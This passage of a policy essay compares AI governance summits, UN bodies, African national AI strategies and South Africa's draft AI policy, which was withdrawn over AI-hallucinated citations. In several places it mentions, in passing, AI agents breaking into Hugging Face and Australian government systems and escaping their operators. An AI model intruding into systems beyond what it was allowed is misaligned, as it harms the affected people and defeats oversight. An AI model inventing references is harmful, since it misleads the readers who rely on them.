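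According to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*, Australia is spending A$83.5 million over four years on cyber defence in South-East Asia and the Pacific, including training for Pacific public servants. That is about A$21 million a year for the whole region.

Poorer countries also have less power over the companies. Australia could call an OpenAI executive to a hearing and threaten new laws, but it still waited 29 days for an email about a breach the company had already recorded. A small ministry without the staff to spot an intrusion would depend on the company to search its records and notify the right contact.

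## From Bletchley to New Delhi: how the global AI summits changed emphasis

After the Medicare breach, Australia began planning its own rules for companies based in California. Governments have also tried to deal with AI together, mainly at a series of summits that began in Britain in November 2023. Each summit ended with a non-binding declaration. The declarations are still good evidence of what governments were willing to endorse, because diplomats negotiate the wording and any government can refuse to sign. Over 27 months, the wording moved from the danger framing to the development framing.

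The word counts below cover the main text of each declaration and include names such as "AI Safety Summit".

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Misuse and loss of control of the most capable models | Pursuing safety, innovation and inclusion together | Unequal access to AI, and a few firms dominating the market | Too few people and countries sharing in AI's benefits |
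| Role for governments | Build shared evidence about risks and base policies on it | Create safety institutes and link them | Coordinate their efforts and support AI in the public interest | Cooperate through voluntary platforms and guidelines |
| Role for companies | Test models and be open about dangerous abilities | Keep a separate set of safety commitments | Little that is specific | Voluntary measures on security |
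| Uses of "safe" or "safety" | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Uses of "risk" | 17 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Original signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 86 countries and two organisations |

Counting words is a crude method, because the Bletchley declaration is the longest of the four and the New Delhi text uses "secure", "robust" and "trustworthy" where earlier texts used "safe". But neither difference explains why the word "risk" disappeared.

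### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either deliberate misuse or problems of control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what these models could do. The worry about cybersecurity and control was justified, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than three years later.

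The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The signatories hoped that AI would improve health, education and food supplies, and they supported helping developing countries build their own AI abilities. But the declaration's closing agenda for future work dealt only with the risks of frontier models. The summit's most lasting result is probably the scientific review that became Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*.

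South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", which put the development framing on an equal footing with safety for the first time. No low- or middle-income country signed it, because the hosts had invited only a small group of rich countries to the leaders' session. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The signatories included India, Kenya and Nigeria but not China.

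The Seoul summit also produced the most specific promises of the whole series, and they came from companies. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to do three things before the next summit:

- Decide what level of risk from a model would be intolerable.
- Publish how it would keep its models below that level.
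- Commit to not developing or releasing a model if it couldn't.

These promises were also voluntary, and the companies set their own limits, but outsiders could at least check whether a company had published anything. Several companies had not by the time of the Paris summit.

### Paris: the United States and Britain refuse

France called its summit the AI *Action* Summit and held it with India as co-chair. The summit's statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six priorities. The first is making AI accessible to reduce digital divides, and others concern jobs, the environment and preventing market concentration. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments from Seoul, but the only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly meaning disinformation. Unlike the Bletchley text,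 the statement did not mention catastrophic harm.

On 11 February 2025, US Vice-President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity. He said that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future, and that the United States intended to keep its lead. He criticised European internet laws by name and warned other countries against depending on technology from authoritarian governments, which was widely taken to mean China. But he also said that safety concerns wouldn't disappear.

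Vance said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should check whether it would help the public or only the company. This argument deserves more attention than it got. Critics have the same suspicion about Amodei, and it is a fair one. But it is a reason to examine each proposed rule, and Vance used it to argue for fewer rules in general.

The United States and Britain then refused to sign the statement. Reuters reported that the US government gave no immediate reason, but it was probably that the statement committed its signatories to more international governance, which Vance had argued against in his speech. A spokesperson for Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would only sign "initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". The British government later said that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little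 on national security.

The two governments objected for nearly opposite reasons. The United States thought the statement contained too much governance, while the United Kingdom thought it contained too little on security. Three days later, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Some safety advocates had a complaint similar to the UK's, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

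The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) notes that China and India both signed the Paris agreement. That agreement was about access to AI, and the United States rejected it. China had also joined the earlier Western-led agreement at Bletchley, which was about AI's dangers.

### New Delhi and the seven chakras

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country, from 16 to 21 February 2026. The name changed again, to the AI *Impact* Summit. The organisers arranged the work under seven "chakras" (Sanskrit for "wheels"), and each has its own passage in the declaration. The wording below follows the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade.

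| Chakra | What goes with it |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI in other countries |
| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
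| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about widening access |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a handbook on skills |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for AI that uses less energy, and a handbook on infrastructure |

The initiatives are sensible, because the World Bank's advice to adapt what others have built depends on countries learning from one another. A commons of tested projects could help a ministry find, for example, the design of India's monsoon forecasts. Its value will depend on whether anyone checks the entries, because a collection of success stories that governments chose themselves would mislead people.

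The commitments are weak, though. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short document. For most of the initiatives, the signatories only "take note", a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without endorsing it. No initiative has a budget, a deadline or a numerical target.

The passage on safety is even thinner. The organisers first called this chakra "Safe and Trusted AI", but in the declaration it is "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and note that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They don't mention frontier models, misuse or loss of control. Perhaps more surprisingly, they don't mention developing countries either, and refer instead to "all countries".

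Companies made a separate set of voluntary promises, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) calls the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The name resembles that of the Seoul promises, but the content is different. Companies agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and to test their models in more languages and local settings. Better testing in Hindi, Swahili or Yoruba would help users of farm-advice chatbots a lot, but it would not show whether a model can break out of its sandbox.

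### Who signed

The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States had not signed the Paris statement, but its change of position is understandable. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and the declaration does not require any. It includes a commitment to respect "national sovereignty" and imposes no duties. The Paris statement was not binding either, but its signatories committed themselves to new United Nations talks on governing AI, which the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention.

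Press counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ because governments kept joining. When the summit closed, The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which made 89 countries and two organisations, or 91 in all. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) still gave the total as 91 in the second half of March.

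The list is less representative of poorer countries than the summit's purpose would suggest. It includes only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. That is more than in Paris (seven) or at Bletchley (three), but South Africa, Nigeria and the African Union Commission, which all signed in Paris, are missing. Most of the world's poorest countries are missing too. Millennium Post's *AI for All* puts the number of participating countries at about 118, so roughly a quarter didn't endorse the text. Some may not have had the staff to approve it in time.

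### India's own rules

The declaration closely resembles India's domestic policy. In November 2025, the Indian government published AI governance guidelines built on seven principles, or "sutras". One of them is "innovation over restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should take priority over caution when other things are equal. The guidelines recommend no new AI law for now. Instead, regulators would apply existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime, and companies would adopt voluntary safeguards.

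The guidelines do more about danger than the declaration does. They propose an expert committee to advise on policy, give India's AI safety institute a role, and recommend a national database of AI incidents. The database seems more worthwhile after the Medicare breach. But India would depend on companies reporting incidents voluntarily, and OpenAI's agents operated on the other side of the world from the people they affected.

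India's government prefers innovation to restraint, but it can regulate quickly and firmly when it sees an immediate harm. Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, during the summit, require online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video. Platforms must also take down unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or the government. Critics worry about censorship because this leaves little time to question an order.

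### Praise and criticism

The strongest argument for the New Delhi summit is that it put poorer countries' problems on the agenda. A minister from a country without reliable electricity had little to contribute at Bletchley, where the discussion was about models her country would never build. The New Delhi declaration lists affordable internet access first among its seven subjects. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the world had accepted Prime Minister Narendra Modi's "human-centric AI vision". He was praising a summit his own government had hosted, but the range of signatories, from Bolivia to Tajikistan, does show that the subject interested governments that earlier summits hadn't reached.

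Many people had also hoped that the summit would help middle-ranking powers stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Investment mostly goes where there is already power, skilled labour and a large market. India has all three, unlike Malawi, so a summit that succeeded for India did not necessarily help the poorest countries. Those countries also gained little from the Guinness World Record that New India Samachar celebrates, for 250,946 people taking a responsible AI pledge within 24 hours.

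The New Delhi declaration made no concrete commitments, as critics say, but neither did the other three. The criticism that the summit pushed safety aside is more specific to New Delhi, and the texts of the declarations support it. A defender could reply that safety work had by then moved to better places, such as the national safety institutes and Bengio's yearly report, and that more than a hundred governments could not have settled technical questions about frontier models at a summit.

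That reply would be stronger if safety institutes and scientific reports could do what a summit can. The institutes test models only when companies let them, and publishing a report doesn't let anyone make requests of governments the way heads of government can at a summit. The timing was also unfortunate. Less than five months after 91 governments and organisations, including Australia, endorsed a declaration without the word "risk", OpenAI's agents had broken into both Hugging Face and an Australian government site.

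The change in emphasis had at least two causes. India, like other poorer countries, wanted access, skills and investment to come first. The Trump administration wanted fewer restrictions on American companies, in line with the preference for speed in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A declaration about opportunity that imposed no duties suited both governments. It used the language of poorer countries but gave them no money and no influence over the companies.

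### The United Nations

Governments that feel left out of the AI summits tend to prefer the UN General Assembly because each of the 193 member states has a vote there, whereas India and France chose whom to invite to their summits. In 2024, a UN advisory body reviewed seven prominent international AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, belonged to none.

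The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI that year. In March it adopted, without a vote, a US proposal on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese proposal on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure for AI. Each country backed the other's resolution. Neither resolution is binding, and neither covers military AI. The US resolution joined the two framings more closely than any summit declaration, because it treated safeguards as a condition for AI to help development.

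In September 2024, governments also agreed to create two permanent bodies, and a resolution of August 2025 set them up:

- **The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks every year. Its reports can inform policy but not prescribe it, much like those of the UN's climate panel.
- **The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a yearly meeting open to every member state. It has no power to make rules.

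The United States had turned against the UN's AI panel by February 2026, when the General Assembly approved its members days before the New Delhi summit. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats argued that governing AI was not the UN's role. The panel can work without American approval, but it cannot make the leading AI companies, which are American, hand over their test results.

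The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended, nearly twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries, wanted AI rooted in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. These threats are closer to what happened to the families in Telangana than to anything in the Bletchley text, so the Dialogue may become a forum for a third group of worries, about governments misusing AI against their own people.

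In September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had spoken there in July 2023, but this time the chief executives of two rival companies came, two months after one company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Unlike the summits or the General Assembly, the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every country. It's also one of the few places where American and Chinese diplomats regularly meet, and the last part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI depends on agreements between democracies and authoritarian governments.

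But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so a binding limit on frontier models would need the consent of the two countries it would restrict most. A narrower measure, such as a duty to warn a government when an AI system has entered its networks, has better odds because both countries are potential victims and would benefit from it.

### Shanghai and the other New Delhi Declaration

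In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warning that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organization has since launched in Shanghai with 29 founders. Joining might give a poorer country training, computing power or models it couldn't otherwise afford. But a club led by one of the two AI superpowers isn't a neutral source of technology, and Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies wouldn't be either. Relying on one such group carries the risk behind the World Bank's advice to buy from several suppliers.

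Two texts from 2026 are known as the New Delhi Declaration. The first came out of the AI Impact Summit in February, deals only with AI, and has 91 endorsers, including the United States. The second is the leaders' text from the September meeting of BRICS, which India chaired. BRICS includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, but not the United States or any Western European country, so the September declaration does not have American support.

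At the BRICS meeting, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed independent scientific evaluation of AI, which the February declaration had left out. South Africa is not listed among the countries that endorsed that declaration. If the evaluation included testing models, it would also go further than the UN panel, which mainly reviews what others have published. Most governments cannot test a frontier model themselves and have to trust the developer or a rich country's safety institute.

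Like Amodei's embedded evaluators, such tests would depend on the companies' cooperation. China, a BRICS member, could open its own companies' models to them, but BRICS has no authority over American models. Still, the proposal is evidence that poorer countries care about safety as well as access. South Africa imports its frontier AI, so it has good reason to want it tested.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with equal weight on prosperity for all and on trustworthy, safe use. The organisers have brought back the word "safe". They have also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme. People who want countries to do AI research jointly often cite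 CERN as a model, but the announcement does not propose this.

Preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit suggest that many participants are tired of declarations. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), which reports on a consultation by a Swiss foundation, found "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles but don't carry them out. The Swiss government says it wants lasting partnerships and initiatives. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors won't influence the agenda.

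Rösti's views point towards another voluntary text. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that he wants a joint declaration, which the United Arab Emirates would develop further when it hosts the next summit in 2028. He would leave most standards to companies, because he doesn't want to stifle innovation or drive firms out of Switzerland. He welcomed American companies' decision to slow down as a sign that they were managing the risks themselves, and argued that Swiss direct democracy could reduce the impact of the remaining risks.

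A well-governed country can still have an old website with a security flaw, as Australia found. Geneva's organisers could ask companies to promise every government the quick warning of intrusions that a ministry can demand from its own suppliers. This would be a concrete result that doesn't require regulating how anyone builds AI. It would cost very little and help Malawi at least as much as Switzerland.

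## African national AI strategies and South Africa's withdrawn draft

Summit declarations are compromises, so they don't clearly show what any one government would write by itself. National AI strategies are better evidence because each sets out what a government hopes to gain from AI, what it wants to fund and what rules it plans to make. African governments mostly write theirs within the development framing. South Africa's 2026 draft policy also proposed several new bodies to oversee AI, but the government withdrew the draft 16 days after publication because it cited research that didn't exist.

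### Comparing 13 strategies

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, compared the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union (AU). They also collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from the AU and ten governments, dated 2023 to 2026. They read every document in full and rated it by hand because the texts were too few and too varied in style and length for software to sort reliably.

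They rated each strategy on four things:

- **Tone:** "enthusiastic" if the document presents AI as an opportunity, "instrumental" if it presents AI as a development tool that needs managing, and "cautious" if it presents AI as something that calls for restraint.
- **Development emphasis:** how strongly the document links AI to a bigger economy and better public services.
- **Safety:** how prominent risks, ethics and rules are.
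- **Depth:** how specific the plans for carrying out, monitoring and enforcing the strategy are.

Every strategy scored "high" for development emphasis, and all but Mauritania's scored "substantive" for depth. The table gives the ratings that varied, including the safety rating for speeches and statements where Iluobe and Selvan had any.

| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
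|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
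| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | |

In Iluobe and Selvan's ratings of 13 African countries, only Nigeria and Morocco scored as high on safety as on development. The other 11 scored lower on safety than on development, and six of them scored low on safety. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety, though their ratings are slightly more favorable than that, since six of the 13 countries scored medium-high or high.

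Their finding about *which* risks the governments discuss is stronger. They distinguish "proximate" risks, which come from AI that people already use (disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance, cybercrime), from "structural" ones, such as AI concentrating power in a few states or companies, or advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. The strategies are almost entirely about proximate risks, with some exceptions. Kenya's, for example, discusses the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", roughly the idea that foreign companies extract Africa's data as colonisers extracted its raw materials. So Iluobe and Selvan go too far when they conclude that structural risks seem to get "no attention at all".

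The ratings are judgements, and the essay includes no measure of how often two readers would agree on them, so the gap between "medium" and "medium-high" may not mean much. The text also lists Ethiopia among the countries that focus on adoption, although the table rates its strategy medium-high on safety. A high rating for depth applies only to the written plan, and Iluobe and Selvan suspect that the safety passages commit governments to more than they can deliver. Most African states have no strategy, so the 13 countries in the essay are probably better prepared than the rest.

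### What governments promise

Nigeria's strategy is unusual in that it links AI to the country's ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy but also has a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks. Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub, and Ethiopia a centre of excellence. Senegal's strategy treats AI as part of the national development plan and includes little on safety.

Ghana's strategy is the only one of the four enthusiastic documents to score above low on safety. This may be because of recent attempts to influence the country's presidential election with generative AI, which OpenAI reported in 2025. Iluobe and Selvan class Ghana as a "strategic balancer" in its speeches too, meaning its leaders combine big ambitions with some serious discussion of rules.

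The African Union (AU) published its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Its five areas of focus are using AI's benefits, building skills and infrastructure, minimising risks, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. The AU can't make member states follow the strategy, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as a call to action. The strategy puts more emphasis on risk than about half the national strategies do, which suggests that some governments took up the parts about growth more readily than the parts about rules.

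Leaders also tend to talk about risk less than their officials write about it. Of the nine countries with ratings for both a strategy and speeches, four (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Ghana and Rwanda) scored lower on safety in their speeches, and only South Africa scored higher. Ethiopia has the widest gap. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, summed up his view in 2026 as "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

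### Why growth comes first

Abiy's line is the simplest explanation. Iluobe and Selvan call it the "catch-up imperative". A government whose clinics lack staff sees AI as a way to skip a stage of development, as many African countries did when they adopted mobile phones without building out landlines. On this view, safety is something like a luxury good, which people buy after meeting more basic needs. Some would say the same of AI itself. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa shouldn't even be discussing AI while it lacks electricity.

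Governments also write AI strategies for potential investors and donors. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, joined the president's delegation to Silicon Valley in November 2026, while redrafting the country's AI policy. According to The Citizen's *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*, the aims included attracting investment. A minister seeking investment in data centres has little reason to open a strategy with the danger of AI agents escaping their operators. Donors probably have a similar effect, because a strategy full of health and farming projects gives them something to fund.

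It is also unclear who would regulate AI. A data protection office can handle a leak of patient records, because the leak has identifiable victims and breaks an existing law, but no such office is responsible for preventing a loss of control over AI. Many administrations also lack much more basic skills. Mail & Guardian's *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (2026) cites a study of six Central African countries in which 68% of public administrators lacked basic digital skills.

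Africa also produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine learning and large language models, according to a figure Iluobe and Selvan cite. An African law requiring companies to test frontier models before release would apply to almost no domestic companies.

### Whether severe risks are a rich-country concern

The Mail & Guardian article puts the case for ignoring the gravest AI warnings well. It argues that the immediate danger for a subsistence farmer in Kenya is a credit-scoring algorithm, not a rogue supercomputer. The algorithm could refuse her a loan for fertiliser, with no human to review the decision and no court to appeal to.

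That is surely right about what is most likely to hurt her this season. It is a weaker guide for her government, because AI agents can break into a country's systems even if nobody there built or bought the agents, as the Medicare breach showed. People can misuse AI across borders just as easily. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions, and the attempts to influence Ghana's election relied on the kind of model that almost no African company makes. None of this makes a catastrophe more likely, but it undermines the idea that distance from the AI industry protects a country.

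A better version of the argument, which also supports the World Bank's focus on development, is that poorer countries can't stop foreign companies from building dangerous models. This is reasonable about prevention, but some useful safety work can't be left to rich countries. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ. A filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may well miss it in Hausa, and companies have less reason to check. African testers could find such gaps, but only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

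### South Africa's invented references

South Africa's draft combined the two framings. It grew out of a policy framework that the communications department published in August 2024. At a conference in February 2025, a department official warned that a country that didn't work out how to govern AI would be "playing by other people's rules" (ITWeb, *SA's National AI Policy framework under construction but promises much*, 2025). By October, Malatsi was saying that the country needed a policy "rapidly" and complaining that the usual consultations often cause unnecessary delay (Mzekandaba, *Malatsi vows to finalise SA's AI policy*, 2025).

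Cabinet approved the draft in March 2026, and the department published it on 10 April, giving the public two months to comment. CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* describes a plan to make South Africa the continent's leader in AI innovation, with tax breaks, grants and subsidies for companies. The draft also proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority, a safety institute and an "AI Insurance Superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI.

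Several people noticed the fabricated citations at about the same time. Tyronne McCrindle runs Article One, an organisation that promotes public participation in government. He says in *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight* that he had asked the minister for more time to comment when somebody told him that the draft cited a journal that didn't exist. He looked more closely, found six sources that seemed to be fake, and wrote to the minister again. *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* reports that his letter prompted News24 to investigate. Separately, the researcher Damien Charlotin flagged at least four of the citations with software he had built to detect fabricated ones, Techdirt reports.

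News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) describes the most thorough check of the draft's references. The journalists went through all 67 and wrote to the journals' editors. At least six references (9%) were invented, and the journalists couldn't be sure they had found them all. One cited an "AI Policy Journal" that they could not find. Another cited the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, a real journal whose managing editor said it had never published the article or anyone with the first author's surname.

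Specialists call such inventions hallucinations. A language model produces text that is likely to follow from what came before, and academic references have a predictable format of surnames, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers. A model can therefore write a convincing reference to an article that does not exist.

The department at first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that didn't affect the policy's substance or integrity. But on 26 April Malatsi withdrew the draft, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The department suspended two officials while it investigated. The African National Congress demanded that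 Malatsi, who belongs to another party in the coalition, explain himself to Parliament, although its own ministers had approved the draft too.

The evidence concerns the draft's references. Bureaucrats may have had AI software outline the policy itself, but the Mail & Guardian article goes too far in stating this as fact, because nobody has published proof.

A second case came to light within days, when News24 found more than 100 invented references in a Department of Home Affairs policy paper on citizenship and immigration. That department also suspended two officials, but it withdrew only the reference list, because the text never cited any of the sources. Someone had apparently added the list afterwards. The Citizen's *Two Home Affairs officials suspended after AI 'hallucinations' found in policy paper* reports that the department hired a law firm to review every policy document it had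 produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. The department also plans to make staff declare their use of AI.

### Using AI and judging it

The Next Web points out that the draft went through civil servants, consultations, the minister and Cabinet without anyone checking its 67 references. At five minutes each, one person could have looked them all up in under six hours. The task needed someone whose job was to check, but no expertise in AI. A ministry without that person will struggle with harder questions, such as whether a supplier's claim of 70% accuracy means anything.

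Because of the invented references, readers of the first draft couldn't tell which proposals rested on research. The proposals may still be sound, and according to Mondaq's *The Hallucinatory Irony Of It All*, the new draft will probably go in much the same direction because the 2024 framework still stands. In allAfrica's *South Africa's AI Policy Cited Fake Research, Created By AI*, a cyber-law lecturer complains that the software manufactured African scholarly authority and attached respected authors' names to work they hadn't done. The mistake was especially unfortunate because African researchers already object that policymakers rely on other people's research.

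The episode also shows that public scrutiny can work. Because the department had published the draft and its sources, a small organisation, a newspaper and an academic could find the fault in about two weeks, and the minister acted within days. In Telangana, where the state kept its welfare software secret, families waited years for the Supreme Court to order checks.

### Where the redraft stands

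In May, Malatsi appointed a panel of seven independent experts under Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand. The panel only advises, while a team led by the communications department, with officials from the Presidency and the State Security Agency, writes the text. According to *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, the team had until 30 November to give the minister a draft. Other departments would then comment until February, and Cabinet would consider it by March 2027.

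Even then, Cabinet would only be approving the draft for public comment, so the new comment period will open almost a year after the first one at the earliest. In May the department had been aiming for January. The official in charge gave no date for a final version. Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, reports that officials told the communications committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it, while MPs considered whether South Africa needs a dedicated AI law.

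The new policy will probably create fewer institutions. The first draft proposed seven, and Rosman says the department itself recognised they weren't very feasible, according to HeadTopics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*, which retells an interview he gave in November. The panel preferred to give existing bodies new duties and to create a new one only where nothing suitable existed. This approach is much cheaper and close to the World Bank's advice. But Olorunju (2026), in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation*, asks whether the existing regulators can get the capacity to oversee AI in their sectors. Losing the safety institute would also be awkward, because at the BRICS meeting in September President Ramaphosa called for independent scientific evaluation of AI.

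Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* that Rosman expects job losses on this scale but thinks there is too little evidence to address them fully in the policy. The panel's wish to stay close to the evidence is understandable after the first draft cited invented sources. The drawback is that nobody has yet measured AI's largest possible effects. Even without a confident forecast, a policy could still set out what the government will monitor and what it would do if losses mounted.

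### African critics of both framings

Geci Karuri-Sebina, who teaches governance at the University of the Witwatersrand, rejects the idea that Africa should simply buy AI and enjoy the benefits. "We have become a market for foreign consumption and raw data extraction," she says in the Mail & Guardian article. She cites a study that found that foreign companies, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Huawei, control 80–90% of cloud infrastructure in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Governments ask some of the same companies to train their officials in how to regulate AI. McCrindle, who also suspects corporate influence, asked the minister for the 32 submissions on the 2024 framework, including Microsoft's and Huawei's, to see how much companies had influenced the policy.

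The Mail & Guardian article is just as critical of rules and worries borrowed from abroad, accusing African states of copying the European Union's AI law or American risk frameworks without having the institutions to enforce them. But Karuri-Sebina doesn't dismiss the long term. She and Rosman propose that governments think on three levels: harms that are happening now, such as biased algorithms and layoffs; changes to work and the economy over the next five to ten years; and what it will mean to be human alongside AI. The article says African regulators spend nearly all their effort on present harms.

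Her remedies include publicly owned computing clusters and software that communities help to design. Business Day (2026) reports that the AI researcher Vukosi Marivate makes the economic case for building more at home, arguing that no country can capture the real value of AI as a consumer. Taken literally, this is too strong. A farmer who uses a forecast to plant at the right time gains from it no matter who owns the model, and Penda's clinics in Nairobi pay only about four cents a patient to use OpenAI's. But a country that is only a consumer gives up the profit, the skilled jobs and much of the say over how the product works.

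How much a government should pay to keep those depends on which part it wants to own. The officials redrafting South Africa's policy are discussing "model sovereignty", meaning language models that work in the country's official languages. Adapting a downloadable model could achieve much of that at a modest price, but the official in charge says computing power needs huge investment. Egypt has already launched a national language model, Karnak, and her department worries that South Africa's neighbours are moving faster.

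Owning more of the technology wouldn't settle who makes the rules. South Africa has had a privacy law and a regulator to enforce it for years. But McCrindle points out that Google and Meta, which hold the private data of millions of South Africans, both claim in a legal dispute with that regulator that South African law doesn't apply to them. Companies could raise the same objection to a new AI law.

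## The United States and the European Union: opportunity first and risk first

Most governments have little influence over the leading AI companies. The United States has more because most of these companies have their headquarters there. The European Union (EU) also has more because few companies want to lose access to its market of roughly 450 million people. In 2025 the two used that influence in nearly opposite ways. The Trump administration wanted AI companies to build faster and sell more abroad, while the EU was phasing in a law that sorts AI by how much harm it could do. Events in 2026 disrupted both approaches.

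### Speed and exports

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. Its more than 90 recommendations cover faster innovation, more data centres and power, and the use of AI in foreign policy. Federal agencies were to find and remove rules that slow AI down, and to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. The government would also help companies sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, so that allies would not come to depend on China.

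The Action Plan is optimistic about AI in a different way from the World Bank. The bank considers what AI could do for a clinic in Malawi, while the plan treats other countries mainly as customers and AI mainly as a contest. Vice-President Vance had made much the same case in Paris five months earlier.

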